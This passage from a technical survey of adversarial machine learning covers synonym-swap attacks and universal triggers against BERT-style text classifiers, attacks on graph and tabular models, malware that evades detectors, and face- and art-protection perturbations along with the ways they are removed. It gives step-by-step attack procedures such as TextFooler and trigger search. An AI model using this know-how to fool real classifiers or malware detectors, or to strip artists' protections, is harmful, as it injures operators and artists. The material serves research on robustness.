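Most attacks on images exploit oversensitivity, a model's reaction to changes that don't matter. Jia and Liang found that models overlooked changes that did matter, such as NBC in place of ABC, and called this fault overstability. The invariance-based image examples exploit the same fault. Training against small gradient-based perturbations may therefore not help against it. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) found that such training raised scores on Jia and Liang's examples mainly by improving the model's ordinary accuracy.

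### Replacing words with synonyms

TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced, needs only the victim's class scores. It works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the true class's score falls. If the score drops from 0.95 to 0.60 without the word "contrived", that word's importance is 0.35. When a deletion changes the predicted class, the rise in the new class's score counts too.
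2. Take the most important word, skipping words such as "the", and list up to 50 close synonyms. Two words count as synonyms if the cosine between their vectors is high enough, in vectors trained to bring synonyms together.
3. Drop candidates with a different part of speech, and those that change the sentence too much according to a program that turns whole sentences into vectors.
4. If any remaining candidate changes the model's answer, use the one that keeps the sentence most similar, and stop.
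5. Otherwise use the candidate that lowers the true class's score most, and continue with the next word.

The table gives results for BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text and then adapted to each task. The SNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Task | Average length, words | Accuracy before, % | Accuracy after, % | Words changed, % | Queries |
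|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, short film reviews | 20 | 86.0 | 11.5 | 16.7 | 166 |
| IMDB, long film reviews | 215 | 90.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 | 1,134 |
| Yelp, business reviews | 152 | 97.0 | 6.6 | 13.9 | 827 |
| AG, news topics | 43 | 94.2 | 12.5 | 22.0 | 357 |
| Fake news detection | 885 | 97.8 | 19.3 | 11.7 | 4,403 |
| SNLI | 8 | 89.4 | 4.0 | 18.5 | 60 |

The ranking in the first step matters a lot. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT kept 68.3% accuracy on the short film reviews. The examples made for BERT transferred poorly on long reviews, where two older word-based models still classified about 85% of them correctly.

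Two judges compared 100 altered sentences from short film reviews and 100 from SNLI with the originals. Their labels for the original and altered versions matched for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the SNLI examples, and they rated most altered sentences as similar to the originals.

### How many of these examples are valid?

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked a stricter question and reached a less favourable conclusion. They argue that two sentences can seem similar because they share most of their words, even if their meanings differ, so they asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning. They required an average score of 4 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28, and those of GeneticAttack, an earlier synonym attack, averaged 2.70. In one TextFooler example,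 a "riveting" and "romantic ride" became a "baffling" and "sappy motorbike".

Morris and colleagues propose four constraints on adversarial text: preserved meaning, correct grammar, limited change to the characters, and an unsuspicious appearance. Which of these apply depends on the attacker, as Gilmer and colleagues argue for images.

Both attacks also damaged the grammar. A grammar checker found new errors in 38% of the altered texts, such as "A grates, lanky flick" for "A grating, emaciated flick". Such an attack is easy to stop because a defender can run a grammar checker too, as *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) points out. People judging whether short reviews were real or altered by TextFooler were also right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

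Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its limits. The new version, TFAdjusted, requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the swapped words and 0.98 between the sentences, and it rejects any change that adds a grammatical error. The table compares the two attacks on BERT.

| Dataset | TextFooler, success % | TFAdjusted, success % | Meaning preserved, TextFooler | Meaning preserved, TFAdjusted |
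|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0 | 13.9 | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2 | 5.3 | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6 | 10.6 | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5 | 7.2 | – | – |
| MNLI, similar to SNLI | 95.1 | 14.8 | – | – |

Requiring adversarial text to keep its meaning reduces an attack's success rate far more than requiring it to stay grammatical. On the MR dataset, removing the limit on word similarity raised TFAdjusted's success rate from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the grammar check raised it only to 11.6%.

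The limits had also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler had appeared to beat GeneticAttack because its limits were looser. With the same limits, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often (12.0% against 10.6% on MR), although it needed about 160 times as many queries.

These results suggest that BERT is fairly robust to replacing words with true synonyms, but they don't show that it is robust to every edit that keeps the meaning. Rephrasing a whole sentence allows many more changes, and a threshold as high as 0.98 probably excludes some changes that keep the meaning.

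### Triggers that work on any text

Like universal perturbations of images, a universal trigger is a fixed piece of text that an attacker can add to any input. Spammers' lists of good words were an early version of the idea. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, find triggers for neural networks by extending HotFlip. The search starts with a placeholder such as "the the the" in front of a batch of texts and averages the gradient of the loss over the batch. For each word in the trigger, it then looks through the vocabulary for the replacement e′ that minimises

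(e′ − e)·∇L,

where e is the vector of the current word and L is the loss for the answer the attacker wants. A beam search tests the best candidates on the batch, and the process repeats with new batches.

Adding the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" to positive film reviews lowered a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger lowered it to 46%, and a ten-word trigger to 13%. The researchers had excluded words that express an opinion, so the triggers could not contain explicit criticism of the film.

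Single words were even more damaging in SNLI. On pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, putting "nobody" in front of the second sentence cut one model's accuracy from 89.5% to 0.03%. The accuracy of a model the search had not used fell from 90.9% to 0.5%. Adding "nobody" can change what a sentence claims, so some of these errors may be defensible. But words such as "championship" had nearly the same effect. Wallace and colleagues trace the triggers to biases in the dataset, where certain words often appear with certain labels. Triggers were much weaker on contradictions, where they lowered accuracy by 8 to 19 percentage points on average.

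A filter can easily detect strings like "zoning tapping fiennes". *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) look for triggers that read like ordinary language.

### Attacking a node through its neighbours

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as scientific papers joined by citations. In node classification, a model knows the labels of some nodes and predicts the rest, for instance each paper's topic. A graph convolutional network (GCN) bases each prediction on the node's own features and those of its neighbours. With one hidden layer, it computes

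Z = softmax(Â·ReLU(Â·X·W₁)·W₂).

Each row of X holds one node's features, and W₁ and W₂ are learned weights. Multiplying by Â replaces each node's values with a weighted sum of its own values and its neighbours'. Since the network does this twice, the prediction for a node depends on all nodes up to two edges away from it.

Adding one edge to a graph can change a node's label. Suppose a simplified model averages the scores of a node and its neighbours, and a positive average gives the correct label. The node and its three neighbours each have a score of 0.4. If the attacker links the node to another with a score of −2, the average becomes (4 × 0.4 − 2)/5 = −0.08, and the label changes. With 30 neighbours instead of three, the average would only fall to about 0.33, and the label would stay the same.

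#### Nettack

Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, presented Nettack, which changes edges and features to make a GCN mislabel one chosen node. Nettack attacks a simpler surrogate. Without the ReLU, the two weight matrices merge into one, W, and the class scores become Â²XW. The attack tries to raise the best wrong class's score for the target node as far as possible above the original class's score:

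1. Compute what the score difference would be after each allowed change to a single edge or feature.
2. Make the change that raises the difference most.
3. Repeat until the budget of changes runs out.

Nettack is fast because changing one edge affects only a few entries of Â², which it can update without recomputing the whole matrix. Its surrogate model is also linear in the features, so the gradient gives the exact effect of changing any one of them.

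Nettack restricts which changes it makes, because a budget alone doesn't make them hard to notice. In many real networks, a few nodes have many edges and most have few, roughly following a power law. Nettack uses a statistical test to compare the distribution of edges per node before and after a change, and rejects the change if the distributions differ even slightly. The test is so strict that it would reject 95% of pairs of graphs drawn from the same power law. For features such as the words in a paper, Nettack adds a word only if it often appears alongside the words already there.

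In a **direct** attack, the attacker changes the target node's own edges or features. In an **influencer** attack, the attacker controls only other nodes. For example, a fraudster might use hijacked accounts to change the prediction for an account they don't control. Influencer attacks are harder because their effect has to pass through at least one other node, where it mixes with the influence of that node's other neighbours.

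Models of this kind usually train on the same graph they label, so Zügner and colleagues retrained the victim model after each attack. This makes Nettack a poisoning attack by the usual definitions, although it also works as an evasion attack if the trained model stays fixed. A few changes lowered accuracy sharply, and the attacks transferred to other types of model.

However, the surrogate limits how well these attacks transfer. *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure* (2019) compared Nettack with an attack designed for older methods that spread labels along edges. Nettack was stronger against a GCN, but the other attack was much more effective against the older methods, where it made the classifier miss more than 90% of the target nodes.

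#### Larger graphs and stronger tests

Nettack's greedy search can miss combinations of edges that work well together. PGD avoids this by assigning a probability to every possible edge change. It adjusts these probabilities using gradients, then draws several random graphs from them and keeps the most damaging one within the budget. But the number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. The citation network Cora-ML, one of Nettack's test graphs, has 2,810 nodes and about 3.9 million possible edges, while a graph of a million nodes has about 500 billion.

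In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021), Geisler and colleagues attack graphs more than 100 times larger than those in earlier work by keeping only a random block of possible edges in memory. After each round, they keep the promising edges and replace the rest with new random candidates. They also change the loss, because an attack on many nodes at once can waste its limited edge changes on nodes the model already gets wrong. PGD has the same problem in segmentation, where it wastes changes on pixels that are already misclassified.

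Tests of graph defences had repeated the mistakes of early image defences. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues surveyed 49 defences in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023, first presented in 2022) and found that almost nobody had tested one with an attack designed to defeat it. They chose seven popular defences before running any experiments and built such attacks for each. None of the defences was as robust as its designers had reported, and some did worse than an undefended GCN.

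Several of the defences remove edges that look suspicious. Jaccard-GCN deletes edges between nodes with very different features, because earlier attacks tended to add such edges. An attacker who knows this can evade the defence by adding edges only between similar nodes. SVD-GCN replaces the graph with a simplified approximation, which filters out most of Nettack's changes and makes gradients unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues used a smoother approximation when computing the attack, so that the attack would add edges that survived the filter. In two of their tests, this reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to 24% and 9%.

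Most of the seven defences were the most cited of their type, so the result may not hold for all 49. The study also left out adversarial training, which had held up better than most other defences on images.

### Rows of a table

A table row describing a loan applicant might mix numbers, categories and yes-or-no entries. The applicant can't change some of them, such as a date of birth. Others have a fixed range or a short list of allowed values, and some depend on each other. For example, an applicant can't have more open credit accounts than total accounts, and the monthly payment follows from the amount, interest rate and length of the loan.

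Such relations can greatly increase the number of steps an attack needs. Suppose each extra open account lowers a model's risk score by 0.2, each extra account in the total raises it by 0.15, and the applicant has five open accounts out of eight. Reopening the three old accounts lowers the score by 0.6. After that, each newly opened account also adds one to the total, so it lowers the score by only 0.05. Lowering the score by 0.8 therefore takes seven steps, instead of the four it would take if the total stayed fixed.

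Lp norms suit tabular data poorly because they weight all features equally and treat increases and decreases alike. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, note that a spammer can buy new domain names more cheaply than new hosting servers, and that removing a digital signature from malware is easier than adding one from Microsoft. They train the tree ensemble with separate limits on how far each feature can increase or decrease. In detecting spam links on Twitter, the total cost of evading their best model was 10.6 times that of evading an ordinarily trained one. Experts have to set the costs of changing each feature, so the gain depends on how well they know the attacker.

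#### Gradient and evolutionary attacks

An ordinary PGD step usually produces an impossible row. CAPGD, which Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy introduced in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), leaves immutable features unchanged and adds a penalty to the loss for breaking a relation between columns. It also repairs entries that other columns determine, for example by recalculating a monthly payment. Like Auto-PGD, it adjusts its own step size. CAPGD lowered accuracy by up to 81 percentage points more than earlier gradient attacks.

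CAA runs CAPGD first, then MOEVA, a slower evolutionary search, on the rows that CAPGD failed to change. MOEVA keeps a population of altered rows and favours those that fool the model, stay close to the original and break few rules. CAA was the strongest attack in 17 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, and ran up to five times faster than MOEVA alone.

*TabularBench* (2024), by the same researchers, used CAA to test more than 200 deep-learning models on five tasks from finance, healthcare and security. Models with similar accuracy on unaltered rows could differ greatly in accuracy under attack, so a company can't choose a robust model by its accuracy on unaltered rows. Some ways of adding artificial training data improved accuracy on unaltered rows but reduced robustness.

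Newer tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN and TabICL, need no training on the task itself. They take a set of labelled rows and a new row as input, and predict the new row's label in one pass. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) found that small, valid changes to the new row could reduce the models' accuracy considerably, even when the labelled rows stayed the same. The attacks also transferred to random forests and boosted trees, so an attacker could use a public foundation model as a surrogate. Replacing some of the labelled rows with adversarial ones improved robustness without changing the model's weights.

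### From a feature vector to a real object

Even a row that satisfies every known rule may not correspond to anything an attacker can make. A malware detector, for example, might turn an Android app into a list of the permissions and functions it uses. An attack in **feature space** changes that list, while an attack in **problem space** must produce a working app. An attacker usually can't compute the app from the list, because many apps share a list and some lists belong to no working app. The 2013 attack on PDF malware detectors avoided most of this difficulty, because keyword counts are easy to raise.

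*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2020), by Pierazzi and colleagues, sets four requirements for a realistic attack. The attacker must have a way to make each change, the altered object must still do its job, it must look plausible on inspection, and the changes must survive any cleaning the defender does first, such as removing unused code.

Pierazzi and colleagues met these requirements by copying pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones. Each piece also brings features that the attacker didn't choose, which they call side-effect features. Some of these may make the app look more malicious, so the attack selects each piece by its total effect on the classifier. The altered apps evaded both a standard Android malware detector and a version hardened against feature-space attacks.

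The gap is narrower for text, because the attacker submits the edited sentence itself. For graphs, it depends on the edge. A fraudster can link two accounts they control, but can befriend a stranger only if the stranger accepts.

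## Perturbations that protect faces and artworks

People can perturb a photograph or painting before publishing it, so that it misleads models that others build or run without permission. The publisher then takes the attacker's role, with the model's operator as the opponent.

Most of these tools perturb images before they are posted online, and the operator of a model then decides how to use them. The attacks in earlier sections instead alter the input to a finished model. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition*, a survey by Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra (2020), calls getting a face misidentified as anyone else's "dodging". Someone can dodge a camera by wearing printed glasses or a patterned hat. The operator has already chosen a model by then, so the wearer can adapt to it. Someone who posts photos online has to choose the perturbation without knowing how the operator will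 use them, and new pictures of that person, for instance from a security camera, carry no perturbation.

### Moving a face to the wrong place

A face recogniser uses a network called a feature extractor to turn each photo of a face into a list of numbers, called features. Photos of the same person get similar features. The operator keeps a gallery of photos with known names. To identify a new photo, called a probe, the system finds the gallery photo with the closest features or applies a classifier trained on the gallery.

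Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, perturb the gallery photos so that the system learns the wrong features for the user:

1. From a public collection, choose a person whose average features lie far from those of all the user's photos.
2. Pair each of the user's photos, x, with a photo of that person, x_T.
3. Find the perturbation δ that minimises the distance between Φ(x + δ) and Φ(x_T), where Φ is the feature extractor, while keeping a measure of visible distortion below 0.007.

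Suppose a face recognition system represents each photo by a single number. Alice's real photos lie near 0, Bob's near 3 and the chosen stranger's near 10, and Fawkes moves Alice's published photos to 9. A new picture of Alice at 0.5 is 8.5 from her photos in the system's gallery but only 2.5 from Bob's, so the system identifies her as Bob. This works only if the gallery includes someone whose photos are closer to the new picture than Alice's altered ones are, though that person need not be the stranger. In one test, protection rose from 68% with two people in the system to over 99% with more than six.

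Shan and colleagues claimed that their perturbations, which they call cloaks, gave at least 95% protection regardless of how the operator trained the model. Cloaks transferred poorly between ordinary feature extractors, so the team computed them on adversarially trained extractors instead. They also uploaded 50 cloaked photos of one researcher to three commercial services and tested the services on 32 unaltered photos. None of the services recognised any of the test photos when the cloaks came from adversarially trained extractors. With ordinary cloaks, protection was 100% on Microsoft's service, 34% on Amazon's and 0% on Face++.

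### LowKey

*LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) is designed for systems that keep the feature extractor fixed and only search the gallery. It alters a photo to maximise the distance between its features and those of the original, averaged over four extractors, minus a penalty for visible change. It doesn't move the features toward a particular target person. LowKey measures the distance both with and without blurring the altered photo, so that the perturbation relies less on fine noise. Each step also includes the cropping and resizing that a recogniser does before extracting features.

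Cherepanova and colleagues protected the gallery photos of 100 people in a much larger collection. The table gives the percentage of probes that each service still recognised. "Top 50" means the right person appeared among the 50 closest matches, which may be enough for police compiling a list of suspects.

| Service and test | Unaltered gallery | Gallery with Fawkes | Gallery with LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
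| Amazon, top match | 93.7 | 77.5 | 0.6 |
| Amazon, top 50 | 95.4 | 94.9 | 2.4 |
| Microsoft, top match | 90.5 | 74.2 | 0.1 |

Fawkes did far worse here than in its designers' test, which used only one person's photos on each service. LowKey's advantage also shrank on large pictures. In a test with ten people, Amazon's service placed the right person in the top 50 for 32.5% of probe images, even at LowKey's strongest setting.

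The changes that protect a face are visible. LowKey alters the texture of the skin and adds spots, while Fawkes at its highest setting can draw what look like moustaches or lines on the nose. When Cherepanova and colleagues raised the penalty on LowKey's changes to make them smaller, Amazon's top-50 recognition rate rose from 2.4% to 17.2%. They suggest that it may be impossible to fool the best recognisers without visible changes.

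### Why the later mover has the advantage

Fawkes had 500,000 downloads by April 2021 and more than 840,000 by May 2022. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that such tools cannot protect their users for long. Once an operator has copied a photo, its perturbation cannot change, but the operator can run new recognisers on it at any time. The photo stays protected only if the perturbation fools every one of them. If each new recogniser had a 20% chance of resisting the perturbation, independently of the others, the photo would have a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of fooling all of the first ten.

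An operator who doesn't want to wait can train the recogniser on photos altered by the protection tool. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran Fawkes and LowKey on public photos of other people and trained an extractor to give the altered and unaltered versions similar features. Without this training, the recogniser misidentified 55% to 77% of a protected user's probe photos, compared with 8% for an unprotected user. With it, protected users were no safer than unprotected ones. This training is easier than ordinary adversarial training because the perturbations stay fixed while the model learns. A separate detector identified altered photos with 99.8% precision and recall, so using a protection tool could also draw attention to its user.

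They then tested the tools on recognisers whose training did not account for them. In the table, "works" means the tool substantially raised the recogniser's error rate.

| Recogniser | Fawkes 0.3, July 2020 | LowKey, January 2021 | Fawkes 1.0, April 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace | works | works | works |
| FaceNet, VGG-Face, ArcFace, Celeb1M | fails | works | works |
| MagFace, March 2021 | fails | works | fails |
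| CLIP, January 2021, adapted to faces | fails | fails | fails |

LowKey still worked against MagFace, a recogniser released two months after it. But MagFace was trained on the same face dataset as LowKey's own extractors, so this was a fairly easy case of transfer. The failures are also weaker evidence than they seem that protection weakens over time, because Fawkes 1.0 came out after both of the models that defeated it, and the first version already failed on older models. A separate test on ImageNet shows the effect of time more clearly. Perturbations computed on four leading networks from 2015 fooled other networks of that period but had almost no effect on later ones.

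Updating Fawkes doesn't protect photos already online. Fawkes 1.0 completely defeated Celeb1M when a user had applied it to every photo. When half the photos instead carried the older version's perturbation, which Celeb1M resists, Celeb1M's error rate was only 6%.

A single unaltered photo can also undo most of the protection. In the example with Alice and Bob, one real photo of Alice at 0 would be the closest match to the new picture at 0.5. Shan and colleagues anticipated that unaltered photos might leak and proposed posting extra photos under a second, fake identity, which kept protection above 80% when half of the user's own photos were unaltered. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues reply that an operator can build the gallery from photos posted before such tools existed.

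Their experiments used tidy collections of celebrity photos and protected one person at a time, which may have helped the operator. But they counted only the top match, which favours the user.

### Spoiling an edit

Image generators create another risk, because anyone can download a photo and use a model to change it. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) introduced PhotoGuard to make such edits fail. The person publishing the photo attacks a model that is already trained, as in ordinary evasion, but still has to act before knowing which model the editor will use.

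PhotoGuard targets latent diffusion models, which first use an encoder E to compress the picture into a shorter list of numbers, called a latent. The model adds noise to the latent, removes it in many steps guided by a text prompt, and decodes the result into a picture. PhotoGuard has two forms, both of which use PGD with an L-infinity budget of 16/255:

- **The encoder attack** minimises ‖E(x + δ) − z‖², where z is the latent of, say, a plain grey picture. The model then starts its edit from something close to grey.
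- **The diffusion attack** minimises ‖f(x + δ) − t‖², where f is the whole editing process and t is a useless output, such as a grey picture.

In one example, the editor asks the model to turn a photo of two men watching tennis into a wedding picture. After the encoder attack, the model still draws two men in wedding suits, but with obvious faults. After the diffusion attack, the output doesn't follow the prompt and shows no suits. The full diffusion attack needs gradients through every step of the edit, which took more memory than a 40-gigabyte graphics card had, so Salman and colleagues used only a few steps.

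Researchers compared 60 edits of protected pictures with the same edits of the originals. A higher FID, which measures the distance between two sets of images, means a larger difference, as does a lower SSIM, which measures the similarity between two images.

| Perturbation | FID | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise of the same size | 82.6 | 0.75 |
| Encoder attack | 130.6 | 0.58 |
| Diffusion attack | 167.6 | 0.50 |

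The perturbations clearly change the edit more than noise does. But these scores show only that the edit changed, and the changed edit could still convince people. Salman and colleagues limited the size of the perturbation to keep it hard to see, although their limit is four times the usual one for robust ImageNet models.

They also warn that cropping, rotating or filtering a picture may remove the protection. *DCT-Shield* (2025), which works on an image's frequencies instead of its pixels, notes that earlier tools can survive JPEG compression better if they are allowed to change the picture more, but this makes it visibly noisy. *MIRAGE*, a protection tool from June 2026 that shares its name with the study of missing images mentioned earlier, reports that existing methods cannot protect pictures from some editing models.

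### Disturbing what a generator learns

A forger usually copies an artist's style by fine-tuning a public image generator, which means training it further on some of the artist's works. *Glaze* (2023) perturbs the works so that the generator learns a different style. Tools made for faces do poorly at this because a generator's features represent objects, positions and colours as well as style, and these tools spread the limited perturbation across all of them.

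Glaze instead uses a second program to redraw the artwork in another style, such as Van Gogh's, with the same content. It then minimises

‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x + δ)‖² + α·max(v − p, 0),

where x′ is the redrawn picture, v measures the visible change, p is the budget for it and α sets the penalty for exceeding it. Since x and x′ differ mainly in style, the perturbation acts mostly on style. The target style is different enough from the artist's own for people to notice when the forger's model produces it.

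Glaze's designers surveyed 1,156 artists. Over 93% believed the tool protected their styles effectively, and over 92% found the changes small enough not to reduce the value of their art.

Other tools interfere with training more directly. A diffusion model learns by predicting the noise added to an image, and fine-tuning adjusts its weights to reduce the prediction error. *Anti-DreamBooth* (2023) perturbs photos to make this error as large as possible. It aims to stop people from making fake pictures of someone with DreamBooth, a method that fine-tunes a generator on a few photos of a subject. The protection still worked when two of four training photos were unaltered, but it weakened as the share of unaltered photos grew.

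AdvDM, from *Adversarial Example Does Good* (2023), fills imitations of a protected image with chaotic textures. *Mist* (2023) combines two kinds of perturbation in a weighted sum, because a perturbation that spoils direct edits may do nothing against a model that learns from the picture. The combination worked against DreamBooth, direct edits and textual inversion, which teaches a generator a new "word" for a subject or style. How well it worked depended on the choice of target image.

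### Tests of the style protections

Style protections had more than a million downloads by 2024, when Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth against forgers who make some effort to get around them, in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. Glaze lost much of its effect when the researchers merely switched to another common fine-tuning program. They then deliberately tried to weaken the protections in four ways, mostly by processing the pictures with existing tools before training.

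For each of ten artists, Hönig and colleagues fine-tuned a generator on 18 protected works. Paid raters compared its pictures with those of a generator trained on unprotected works, judging quality and style separately. Their ratings showed that a forger could get around all three tools, and that the best imitations were as good as those made from unprotected art. The raters were not artists, because most artists the researchers approached were reluctant to help expose the tools' faults. The researchers argue that ordinary people's judgments still count because ordinary people are the potential buyers.

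Glaze's developers had criticised an earlier removal method, IMPRESS, for relying on automatic scores and for working poorly on living artists. Hönig and colleagues addressed both objections by using human raters and including five living artists. Their methods also defeated newer versions of Glaze and Mist that came out after the main tests. When they shared their results before publication, Glaze's developers released version 2.1 to resist those particular attacks, but the update can't protect works that a forger has already downloaded.

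*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes LightShed, a 2025 system that learns to detect protected pictures, then reconstructs the perturbation and subtracts it. LightShed worked on several kinds of protection, including Glaze. This suggests that their perturbations have a regular structure that a model can learn. A future tool could make its perturbations less regular.

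LightShed trains on pictures with and without protection, which anyone can produce if the protection tool is public. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) finds that general image models can remove protections without such training. If so, removal may become easier as these models improve, even if nobody works on removal itself.

### Cost, delay or a guarantee

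Salman and colleagues wanted to make malicious editing harder. They didn't promise to stop it, since people could fake pictures long before diffusion models. By that standard, a protection can be useful even if an expert can remove it, as long as most would-be forgers don't bother. The results of Hönig and colleagues cast doubt on even this modest aim, because their methods for removing protections take little skill.

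The value of a delay depends on what the publisher wants to protect. An artist may benefit if a forger can't copy a new series during the months when it sells best. Faces change slowly enough that a recogniser trained on photos of someone at 20 can still identify them at 30, so an operator can keep the photos until the protection can be defeated.

Protection that fails later can also leave people worse off than no protection. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry about users who would have kept their photos offline but post them because they trust the tool. Cherepanova and colleagues warn that LowKey does not always work and that its users should stay cautious about what they reveal.

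A guarantee of protection would have to cover future models, which a publisher acting alone can't test. Salman and colleagues propose that the companies that build generators offer the protection themselves and train every later model to respond to the same perturbations. That would remove the advantage later models have over existing perturbations, but only for models from participating companies. For faces, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues see no comparable technical solution and call for laws restricting facial recognition.
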